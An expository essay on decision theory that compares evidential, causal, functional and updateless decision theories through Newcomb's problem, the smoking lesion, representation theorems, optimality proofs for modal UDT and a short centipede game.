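In EDT, the rule is ordinary conditional probability. Writing *V* for the utility of the outcome and E for an expected value, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

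E(*V* | observation = *x*, act = *a*)

This rule is very attractive because it needs only the agent's probabilities, but its verdict depends on what she already expects to do. Suppose she can take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars and is certain that she will take the 1. Taking the 100 then has probability zero, so she has no conditional probability with which to evaluate it. The rule can still fail if she is slightly uncertain. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a cosmic ray very occasionally makes an agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a hospital check that costs 1,000 dollars. If she almost always takes the 1 dollar, taking the 100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray. She therefore expects to lose about 900 dollars overall if she takes the 100, so she takes the 1. Her expectation is accurate, because on the rare occasions when she does take the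 100, a cosmic ray is usually the cause.

In CDT, the agent supposes an intervention on her act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard way to calculate its effects. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To intervene on a variable, one deletes the arrows that lead into it, gives it the chosen value and follows the outgoing arrows to see what changes. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm because low air pressure causes both. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the arrow from air pressure to needle no longer applies, and the probability of a storm stays where it was. Pearl writes do(needle = low) for the intervention. The CDT agent chooses the act that maximises

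E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

The rule keeps the agent from performing acts merely because they would be good news. But the rule relies on a diagram that someone has to draw, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently detailed model of the world contains transistors or neurons rather than a node labelled "act".

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection with a story about Death, who meets a woman in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He perfectly predicts whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the right city. Surviving is worth 1,000,000 dollars to her, and fleeing costs 1,000. For 1 dollar, she can buy a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict, and if she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of escape. When she compares the cities by CDT, she holds Death's location fixed. If she thinks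 he is in Damascus with probability *p*, fleeing seems to offer a chance *p* of survival and staying a chance of 1 − *p*. One of these is at least 1/2, so the coin seems to add nothing, and she keeps her dollar even though she knows she will die without the coin.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, moves the intervention. The agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and she supposes a different output for that function rather than a different movement of her body. If *P* stands for her probabilities and *G* for her diagram, she chooses the *a* that maximises

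E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The agent now uses the observation *x* to pick out which output to suppose, here the function's output for the input *x*, rather than to revise her probabilities about the boxes. This is why she takes one box in the transparent problem even though the formula mentions only acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, but they write the simpler one because they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

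Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, argues for including mathematical functions in a diagram of causes, using an example that involves no choice. Engineers in the Maya lands and in Song dynasty China, who have never been in contact, each build a machine to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer knows that both machines work, but she does not know the product. If her diagram contains only physical causes, it treats the outputs as independent once she knows the state of each machine. After seeing an odd third digit in China, she would still give an even third digit in the Maya lands a probability of 1/2, when it should be close to zero. Adding a node for the product, with an arrow to each output, corrects the mistake.

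A causal theorist could accept that node as a representation of what the observer does not know. But she would still deny that an agent should imagine changing the node's value when deciding what to do.

UDT combines the same kind of supposition with a choice of policy. If *A* is the output of the agent's decision algorithm, she finds the policy π that maximises

E(*V* | do(*A* = π))

and then performs π(*x*), the act which that policy assigns to her observation. The two parts are separable, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a version of CDT that selects policies. It succeeds against a blackmailer who forecasts whether the agent would pay and makes the threat only if she would. It fails if the blackmailer makes the forecast from a copy of the agent's original code, because nothing the agent does now has any causal effect on that copy.

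### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has the same structure as the gum problem. In an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. We assume that everyone with the lesion smokes, that nobody else does, and that half of all people have the lesion. We also assume that the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a probability of 1/2 to the box being full.

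| | One box | Both boxes | Refrain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| FDT and UDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | 500,000 | 500,500 |

The EDT agent gets the same numbers twice because, to her, the problems differ only in their labels. Leaving 1,000 dollars behind is evidence for the million in one case, and giving up smoking is evidence for good health in the other. Altair works out the condition for a similar problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. If the small pleasure is worth *s* and the disease costs *B*, an EDT agent takes the pleasure only if

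*s*/*B* > P(disease | pleasure) − P(disease | no pleasure)

With the smoking figures, the left side is 0.001 and the right side is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes regardless of this condition, because her intervention cuts the arrow from the lesion to the act. Her chance of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking is worth 1,000 dollars more.

The FDT agent's diagrams resemble those for TDT. They have an arrow from her decision function to the predictor's forecast, but none from it to the lesion. So when she supposes that the function has a different output, the contents of the box change in her model but her chance of cancer does not.

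The gain from smoking is 500 rather than 1,000 because the agent's decision as someone who likes smoking affects only the half of cases in which she has the lesion. As Yudkowsky and Soares set up the problem, people with the lesion like smoking, people without it slightly dislike it, and the agent cannot tell which kind of person she is.

In both problems the agent observes nothing before she chooses, so a policy is a single act, and FDT and UDT agree. The differences in the table all come from the supposition rule. EDT and CDT differ because an EDT agent conditions on her act and a CDT agent intervenes on it. CDT and FDT differ over Newcomb's problem because their agents intervene in different places. In the transparent problem, it also matters whether the agent evaluates acts or policies. A CDT agent who could choose a policy before the forecast would leave the 1,000 dollars behind, because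 her policy would affect the forecast.

The smoking lesion is a problematic test of EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that it requires people to be unsure of their own desires. An urge to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, so someone who notices the urge learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the case is contrived. They add, in EDT's defense, that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion as the agent believes. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

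### Supposing that a function has a different output

FDT has a problem that CDT avoids. A fixed function has only one output for a given input, just as 6,288 + 1,048 has only one total. If an FDT agent's function outputs "one box", then to evaluate taking both boxes she has to suppose that it outputs "two boxes", which is mathematically false. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so from this supposition she could prove both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full.

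It does not help the agent to imagine using a different function. The predictor has forecast the output of her actual function, so the agent would still need to work out how that forecast would change.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would revise all the agent's probabilities on the supposition that some mathematical statement holds, but they admit it is unclear how to define this operator. Their formula therefore needs somebody to supply a diagram that already shows what depends on the function's output. Pearl worked out how to find causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an accepted method for finding logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

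The diagram is easy to draw when the other party is an exact copy of the agent, but harder when the copy is written in a different programming language or when another program behaves like the agent without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A person can see at once that the diagram needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm and a source of chance, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no general procedure that would find both.

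Their other attempt searches for proofs instead of using a diagram. The method takes the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, goes through the agent's options, looking for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the outcome follows if the agent's program produces that option. It selects the first option for which it finds such a proof. They try it on a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The programs always act alike, so neither option can be proved to lead to 3. Cooperating can be proved to lead to 2, so the method selects it.

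Explosion, the principle that anything follows from a false supposition, causes errors when the method examines other programs. Suppose the options High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program under examination always produces Low. We can prove in arithmetic that it does not produce Med, so we can also prove that if it produces Med, the payoff is 3. If the search checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the best option, although Med pays only 2. A result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shows that the method avoids this error when it examines itself. But a definition of the best option ought to work for simple programs too, or explain why they are not agents. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

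Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be a theorem. People can describe how internet encryption would fail if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and that description would seem just as good after someone proved that they can't. The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent is still deliberating, because she does not yet know which of her suppositions is false. It helps less once she knows her output and wants to say what would have happened if it had been different. There is no agreed account of either case.

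Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass link one player's choice to another's without any false mathematics, by changing the agent. Game theorists normally assume that if one player switched strategies, the others would carry on as before. Halpern and Pass study translucent players, who may believe that others would find out about a switch and respond to it. Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma above intend to cooperate, and one thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other would find out with probability *e* and defect as well. Switching is then worth 3(1 − *e*) + 1*e*, or 3 − 2*e*. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is better whenever *e* is above 1/2.

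This needs only ordinary beliefs about how people would react, and many real choices leak, for instance through a person's face or manner. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, because the predictor makes its prediction before the choice. The leak would have to come from the chooser's earlier intentions, and a causal theorist will say that the chooser can still change her mind.

### The problem class

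No definition gives an agent the best results in every problem somebody could invent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a silly rule of always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet. It would do very well against a predictor that rewarded exactly the people who followed it. Somebody could also pay a million dollars to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to one-boxers.

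At the other extreme, a class of problems can be too narrow to distinguish the theories. If the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes, EDT, CDT and FDT give the same verdicts, so a theorist who considered only such problems could call any of the three ideal.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Others call similar problems decision-determined. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor does not care why anybody takes one box. A two-boxer may find this too convenient, since she thinks the predictor rewards an irrational act, but the definition excludes only rewards for ways of thinking.

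The definition is informal, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a case where this matters. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while EDT and CDT agents might win. The problem seems to meet the definition, because the punishment depends only on what the agent does, but it is plainly aimed at the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with the result a CDT agent gets when the copy is of the CDT agent. However, they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

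A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev raises a similar doubt, though its rules don't single out any agent. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It gets 1 dollar and she gets 9 because she knew it would predict her choice. A definition has to specify whether its class of problems includes games like this before anyone can judge whether the agent chose well.

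### The measure of success

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by the average utility its followers can expect if they face a problem repeatedly. But simply averaging people's outcomes can favour a choice that Yudkowsky and Soares think is wrong. In the smoking lesion, it favours refraining, because people who refrain have an average of 990,000 dollars and people who smoke have 11,000.

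To get the answer they want, they have to hold the number of people with the lesion fixed when they compare followers of different theories, yet in Newcomb's problem they let the number of full boxes vary with the theory. They have a good reason to treat the cases differently. A CDT agent who would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that could not protect her from cancer. But this reason is about what would change if people followed another theory. The measure therefore contains its own supposition rule, applied to theories instead of acts, and someone who rejects that rule can reject the score.

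*On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay critical of the theory, says its proponents judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The essay argues, against them, that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees 1,000 dollars more, even though most people who do so leave with only 1,000. Both sides agree on how much each group wins, but the essay measures success by what the act adds in the agent's actual situation, while the proponents measure it by how agents with that pattern of behaviour fare across all the situations they might meet.

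Dominance depends on a supposition rule, which specifies what stays fixed while the act changes. This makes it a less neutral measure than it looks, even though nobody wants an act that is worse whatever happens. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates if the forecast stays fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it leaves the agent worse off if the link between the decision function and the forecast stays fixed instead.

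Another possible standard is that following a good theory should not give an agent reason to abandon it. Suppose an agent will shortly be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Under CDT, she should change her program before the copying so that she cooperates, since both copies will inherit the change and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she misses that chance and gets another after the copying, she should reject the same change, because it would now affect only one of the two, even though her preferences are the same. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not identify a best act without a method for constructing the alternatives, and for CDT that method includes the time from which the agent constructs them. Some causal theorists accept the result and hold that a rational person can want to bind her later self.

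Altair defines a correct result as one that maximises expected utility, and says more openly than most that people judge this partly by intuition. On his account, decision theory aims to find a formal criterion that matches educated intuition.

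## How to prove that a verdict follows from the definition

Once somebody has defined an ideal agent, they can try to prove what it chooses. A representation theorem starts from conditions on an agent's preferences and shows that any agent that meets them ranks its options by an expected value. An optimality proof takes a class of problems and shows that no agent does better over that class than one that follows a certain rule.

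### What representation theorems prove

Savage's theorem uses his table of acts and states. It assumes that an agent can rank acts from best to worst, but not that she has any probabilities or utilities. Her ranking has to meet seven conditions. One is that it forms a consistent order, so that if she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, she also ranks tea above water.

Another condition is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence should not affect which of the two she prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known test of this principle, which we can describe as a lottery. The player draws one of 100 tickets, and the options pay these amounts in dollars:

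| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Option B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Option C | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Option D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first 11 tickets should matter to someone choosing between them. The same is true of C and D. On those 11 tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. A person who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. But many people prefer both A, which guarantees a million, and D.

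Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts meets all seven conditions, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to the states, and a matching utility scale, such that the agent prefers whichever of two acts has the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a theorem that suits EDT. Their agent ranks propositions, including propositions about her own acts, by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The central condition concerns news that leaves two possibilities open. If she would rather have a book than a scarf, then learning that a parcel contains one or the other should be no better than learning that it contains the book and no worse than learning that it contains the scarf. If her ranking meets this and some other conditions,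 it fits a set of probabilities and values in which the value of an act is the average that an EDT agent computes. In general, more than one set of probabilities fits the same ranking.

A proof for causal decision theory (CDT) can use Joyce's 1999 theorem. The agent in it ranks prospects by preference and events by likelihood, both on the supposition that she performs a given act. Joyce places conditions on both rankings because preferences alone do not determine beliefs.

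These theorems do not settle Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent can meet Bolker and Jeffrey's conditions and take one box, while a CDT agent can meet Joyce's and take both boxes. An agent who meets Savage's conditions can take one box or both, depending on whether the columns of her table describe what is in the opaque box or whether the forecast is correct.

### From description to advice

A representation theorem shows that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, but we can also describe her in other ways. Suppose her choices fit a probability *P* for each state. Let *b* be the square of *P*, and suppose that she weights each utility by the square root of *b*. She will rank every act as before, because the square root of *b* is *P*. But *b* does not behave like a probability. For a fair coin, it is 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, which add up to 1/2 instead of 1. We cannot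 tell from her choices whether *P* or *b* measures how strongly she believes things.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) also makes the general point that a probability constructed from an agent's preferences need not match the agent's degrees of belief. He credits this criticism to Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011).

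To support advice, the theorem also needs the premise that a rational agent ought to meet its conditions. This is plausible for the condition that her preferences be consistently ordered, but Savage's agent must also rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that keeps her perfectly dry whenever she stands in the rain without a coat. Someone who prefers A and D in Allais's lottery can accept the theorem and agree that no utility scale fits her choices, but still think that certainty is worth paying for and that the sure-thing principle is wrong.

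Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue against both of the usual claims for these theorems. The first is that the theorems show what degrees of belief and utilities are. The second is that they justify two rules of rationality, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that people should maximise expected utility.

One reply is that the theorems define these concepts. Cozic and Hill (2015) set out to assess this claim in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*. If "degree of belief" means the probability in Savage's theorem, there is no separate belief for that probability to match. But then anyone who meets the conditions maximises expected utility by definition, so advising them to maximise it adds nothing to advising them to meet the conditions. Anyone who gives this reply must also explain why the definition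 should use *P* rather than *b*.

A more modest defence is that a theorem breaks a large demand into smaller ones that people can judge separately. Anyone who rejects expected utility has to reject at least one of Savage's conditions, and can say which. This makes the disagreement easier to locate, though it doesn't prove that the conditions are binding.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran defends the expected utility rule without using a representation theorem. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and treats dominance as the most basic requirement on preferences. Applying dominance to Newcomb's problem still requires deciding which states to hold fixed.

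### Decision-determined problems and Gloria

An optimality proof compares agents by their results, so it depends on the problems they face. Yudkowsky specifies a problem by its mechanism, a step-by-step procedure that determines what an agent receives. A problem is decision-determined if the only fact about the agent that the mechanism uses is her decision-type, meaning what she chooses in the decisions she faces at some point in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses her decision-type at 7 a.m. to fill the opaque box and at 8 a.m. to determine which boxes she takes. It does not use her genes, name or reasoning.

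Past results cannot show that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who has taken A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken B was ill for a month. But B would make people with a certain gene ill for only a day, and by coincidence none of them has ever tried it. From the records, only the choice seems to matter, though the outcome also depends on the gene. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is not decision-determined either, because his predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the chooser to toss a coin. Yudkowsky changes this by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable however the agent decides.

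A decision-determined mechanism gives every agent with the same decision-type the same chances of each outcome. For a given utility function, each decision-type *d* therefore has a single expected utility, *f*(*d*). Yudkowsky introduces an agent called Gloria, who knows the mechanism and picks a decision-type for which *f* is highest. The proof that nobody can beat her is short:

1. Any rival has some decision-type *d*, so her expected utility is *f*(*d*).
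2. Gloria has a decision-type *d*\* such that *f*(*d*\*) is at least as high as *f*(*d*) for every *d*.
3. So no rival has a higher expected utility than Gloria.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, *f* is 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so Gloria takes one box.

A blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein shows how Gloria's method differs from EDT. An agent holds shares in a company, and there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent 150 million dollars. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay 100 million dollars if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

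An EDT agent that receives the message treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal. It expects to lose 100 million dollars if it pays and 150 million if it refuses, so it pays. Gloria works out the average loss for each decision-type before any message arrives:

- an agent who would pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars
- an agent who would refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million dollars

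Gloria therefore refuses. A CDT agent refuses too, because paying cannot prevent a scandal.

Yudkowsky similarly claims that no agent can beat a CDT agent over a narrower class, the action-determined problems. A problem is action-determined if its mechanism uses no facts about the agent except acts she has already performed. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so Gloria does as well as a CDT agent on these problems, and she does better in Newcomb's problem.

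The proof about Gloria is easy because her definition already contains most of the conclusion. She is defined as knowing *f*, with no account of how she worked it out. Yudkowsky claims only that she gets better results than a CDT agent over this class of problems, and that a CDT agent who expected such problems would wish to be like her. He does not claim to have shown that she is more rational.

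### An agent that searches for proofs

Some later work replaces Gloria's knowledge with a search. Slepnev described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), building on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov. He writes Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent's own program twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to work out the payoff. The agent can read both programs. It also has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether a statement has a proof in some formal system. The system might be Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The agent then follows three steps:

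1. If the system proves that the agent will not perform some act, perform that act immediately.
2. For each act, look for a payoff such that the system proves "if the agent performs this act, it gets this payoff".
3. Perform the act with the highest payoff.

The system can prove from the program for the boxes that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing pays 1,000. Slepnev then has to show that the system proves no other payoffs. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing pays 42 dollars. The payoff can't be both amounts, so the system would prove that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. This cannot happen if the system is sound, meaning it proves only truths. The agent therefore finds only the two intended payoffs and takes one box.

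Step 1, which Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe", is meant to block spurious proofs. Anything follows from a false supposition, so "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" counts as true whenever the agent does not take one box. A spurious proof is a valid proof of such a statement that does not show what the agent would have earned from the act. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls this difficulty the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

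A spurious proof can make itself relevant. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and does what it shows to be best. Suppose that such an agent faces Newcomb's problem. A malicious helper looks for a proof that one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars, and will hand over any proof that exists. We can then reason as follows:

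1. If this claim has a proof, the agent will receive it and take both boxes.
2. If the agent takes both boxes, the claim is true. Two-boxing does pay 1,000 dollars, and the statement about one-boxing is true because the agent doesn't take one box.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that the claim is true if the claim has a proof.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself.

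So the helper finds a valid proof, and the agent receives 1,000 dollars. The agent has made no logical mistake, but it would have received 1,000,000 dollars if its program had taken one box.

Modal UDT avoids this trap by using the proof search that Soares and Fallenstein apply to the prisoner's dilemma. The search goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and if it finds no suitable proof for any of them, the agent performs a default act. "Modal" refers to provability logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that" and lets theorists calculate what these agents do.

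In Newcomb's problem, the best imaginable outcome is 1,001,000 dollars. The agent would perform the first act it found that provably led to this outcome. But no act leads to it, because the predictor runs the agent's program and is always right, so a sound system has no such proof. The search moves on to 1,000,000 dollars, finds a proof that one-boxing leads to it, and stops. The agent never reaches the payoff of zero, so it never looks for a proof that one-boxing pays nothing.

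### The optimality theorem for modal UDT

Fallenstein published a general result about modal UDT in January 2015. It has four conditions:

- The problem has a finite number of acts and outcomes, and formulas of provability logic can describe it.
- The logic can prove that any two agents who perform the same act get the same outcome. Fallenstein calls such problems provably extensional, and the idea is close to Yudkowsky's decision-determination.
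- The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic together with a true extra axiom that states which outcome follows from each act.
- The search has no time limit.

Under these conditions, modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent can get in the problem. The extra axiom lets the agent prove that some act leads to the best outcome that follows from any of the acts, so the search stops there at the latest. If the search stopped earlier, the agent would have proved that some act leads to an even better outcome, and would perform that act. Since the system is sound, the agent would then get that better outcome, which is impossible because no act leads to one.

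The extra axiom seems to give the agent the answer. The follow-up, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, requires only that the system can prove what a rival agent chooses and what the rival gets. Modal UDT then does at least as well as the rival. A consistency axiom can also replace the extra axiom. It states that arithmetic is free of contradictions, that it remains so when this statement is added as an axiom, and so on for enough rounds. The number of rounds needed depends on the problem, so the theorem provides a strong enough system for each problem but no single system for all of them.

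The result also depends on the predictor running the agent's program. If the predictor instead fills the opaque box only when it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the agent will take one box, modal UDT performs its default act, whichever that is.

An agent that learns about its situation only by asking what is provable cannot do best at both of two simple games. It wins the first if arithmetic can prove that it presses the left button, and the second if arithmetic can prove that it presses the right button. A program that always presses left wins the first game, and one that always presses right wins the second. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so the agent would act the same way in both games. To prove that the agent presses different buttons, arithmetic would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

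Giving the agent more power can also make its results worse. In one case from *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, the agent cannot work out the predictor's forecast in advance, and it takes one box and gets the million. In another case, a stronger oracle lets the agent work out the forecast. The predictor proves that this agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

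### Why no rule is best everywhere

For every rule, we can construct a counterpart to the problem that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. Suppose the rule is *R* and the problem has two buttons. A mechanism works out which button an agent following *R* would press in this problem, then pays 1 dollar to anyone who presses that button and 2 dollars to anyone who presses the other. An agent following *R* therefore gets 1 dollar, while someone who always presses the other button, without any reasoning, gets 2 dollars.

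Theorists call these "evil" problems, but they pass the formal test of fairness. The button *R* picks is fixed, so any two agents who press the same button get the same payment. Fallenstein proved a version of this result in provability logic, based on an earlier informal argument. The result is compatible with the optimality theorem because adding an axiom to modal UDT produces a different rule. The new rule can win at the old rule's evil problem but has an evil problem of its own.

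Choosing at random does not avoid the difficulty. With *N* buttons, the mechanism can pay a prize only for the button that an agent following *R* is least likely to press. The agent presses that button with probability at most 1/*N*, so with ten buttons it wins at most a tenth of the time.

Nobody can beat Gloria at a decision-determined problem, which might seem to make her an exception, but no agent can fit her description in the two-button problem aimed at her. If she knows the mechanism, she knows that the button she does not press pays more. By definition she presses the button that pays more, so she would have to press the button she does not press. The assumption that she knows the mechanism therefore excludes some problems that the definition of the class would allow.

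One defence of the losing rule is that it fails only for lack of information. In some problems like this, finding the answer takes slightly more calculation than the agent can do, and the agent would choose as well as its rivals if somebody told it the answer. This is a good reason not to call the agent foolish, but it also means the proof has to specify how much the agent can calculate, as well as which problems it faces.

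A related result concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. A policy is Pareto optimal over a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy, even one of always doing nothing, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. This is because, whenever two policies act differently, the class contains an environment that rewards only what the first one does.

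A theorist could instead take a weighted average of each policy's results across environments. But Leike and Hutter find that the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, a well-known score of this kind, is entirely subjective because its weights depend on the choice of a reference computer.

An optimality proof needs a restricted class or a set of weights, and most of the argument is about whether the restriction is reasonable.

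### The dispute over fair problems

Nearly everyone agrees that a fair problem should not reward agents merely for following a particular theory. Decision-determined and action-determined problems both exclude such rewards. They differ in whether rewards may depend on a prediction of the agent's act.

A causal theorist can defend the narrower class by arguing that the purpose of deliberation is to bring about good effects through our acts. A predictor that responds to the deliberation itself adds a different kind of effect, as does someone who pays people to believe that the sky is green.

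Yudkowsky answers that the predictor does not care how an agent thinks. In his version of Parfit's stranded traveller, the rescue costs the driver 20 dollars in food and petrol, and the driver wants 100 dollars in return. A selfish driver has an ordinary reason to predict whether the traveller will pay, and no wish to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky adds that CDT gives verdicts on such problems, so its defenders cannot simply say that the theory does not apply.

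The traveller example only partly supports the wider class. People may blush more or less depending on how they reason, and someone who wrongly believes that she will pay might look trustworthy. If so, a real driver's judgement depends on more than the traveller's decision-type, so the problem is not decision-determined and the proof about Gloria does not cover it. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he argues, separately from the proof, that CDT's calculation is inaccurate if the driver's judgement depends even slightly on what the traveller would do.

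Excluding rewards for ways of thinking is principled, since each side would want them excluded if the other side's theory were being rewarded. But admitting predictions to the class does not settle Newcomb's problem. To conclude from Gloria's results that one-boxing is rational, a one-boxer needs the further premise that agents should choose the decision-type with the best results. A causal theorist can accept that one-boxers have the higher value of *f* and still reject this premise.

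### A checklist for judging a proof

The claim that no agent can beat a CDT agent at action-determined problems makes a convenient example.

1. Write out what the agent knows. Yudkowsky describes an agent who can press a brown button for 1,000 dollars or an orange one for 10,000. Unknown to him, pressing the orange button also cancels a payment of 1,000,000 dollars due later in the week. He follows CDT and loses to anyone who presses the brown button, so the claim must assume that the agent knows the effects of his acts.
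2. Try to write an evil problem. A machine could pay extra to anyone who presses the button that a CDT agent would not press. It responds only to an act already performed, so the problem is action-determined. The proof needs some other assumption, such as full knowledge, to exclude it.
3. Look for a rival with a proof of the same form. Gloria does equally well over this class, so the proof cannot show that CDT is better than her rule. With a representation theorem, the corresponding check is whether a competing theory has one too.
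4. Compare the class with the cases in which people want advice. If a driver can read the traveller's face, her problem is not action-determined and the proof does not apply to it.
5. Find the premise that connects the result to "ought", and ask whether an opponent would accept it. A one-boxer can agree that CDT is unbeatable over action-determined problems. She will deny that this makes CDT the right theory for Newcomb's problem, which is not one of them.

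## A worked case: one game and three definitions of a rational player

Two players, A and B, play a short game for money. A moves first and can stop the game or pass. If she passes, B can stop or pass. If B passes too, A picks one of two endings.

| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| A passes and B stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both pass and A picks the first ending | 4 | 3 |
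| Both pass and A picks the second ending | 3 | 6 |

We write each outcome as a pair, with A's dollars first, so the game ends at (2,1) if A stops at once. Both players know these amounts and see every move. A and B have to predict each other, even though the game has no predictor. Theorists have defined rational players who do this in different ways.

### Solving the game from the end

The usual method is backward induction, which starts with the last choice and works towards the first.

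1. At her last choice, A gets 4 from one ending and 3 from the other, so she picks (4,3).
2. B can foresee this. He would get 3 by passing and 4 by stopping, so he stops.
3. A can foresee that B would stop. She would get 1 by passing and 2 by stopping, so she stops.

The result is (2,1), although both players would prefer (4,3). A promise from B to pass would not help, because B gains a dollar by breaking it once A has passed. Parfit's traveller has the same problem, because she gains by breaking her promise once she reaches the city.

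The game is a short centipede game, a type that Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In a version with 100 moves, the players could each finish with about 100 dollars, but by backward induction A still stops at once and takes 2 dollars.

Step 2 looks doubtful because B moves only if A has passed, and according to step 3 a rational A would not pass. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, consider two ways B could explain A's pass in a game with almost the same payoffs. A may have made a mistake, or A may be rational but doubt that B is rational or that B expects A to choose well at the end.

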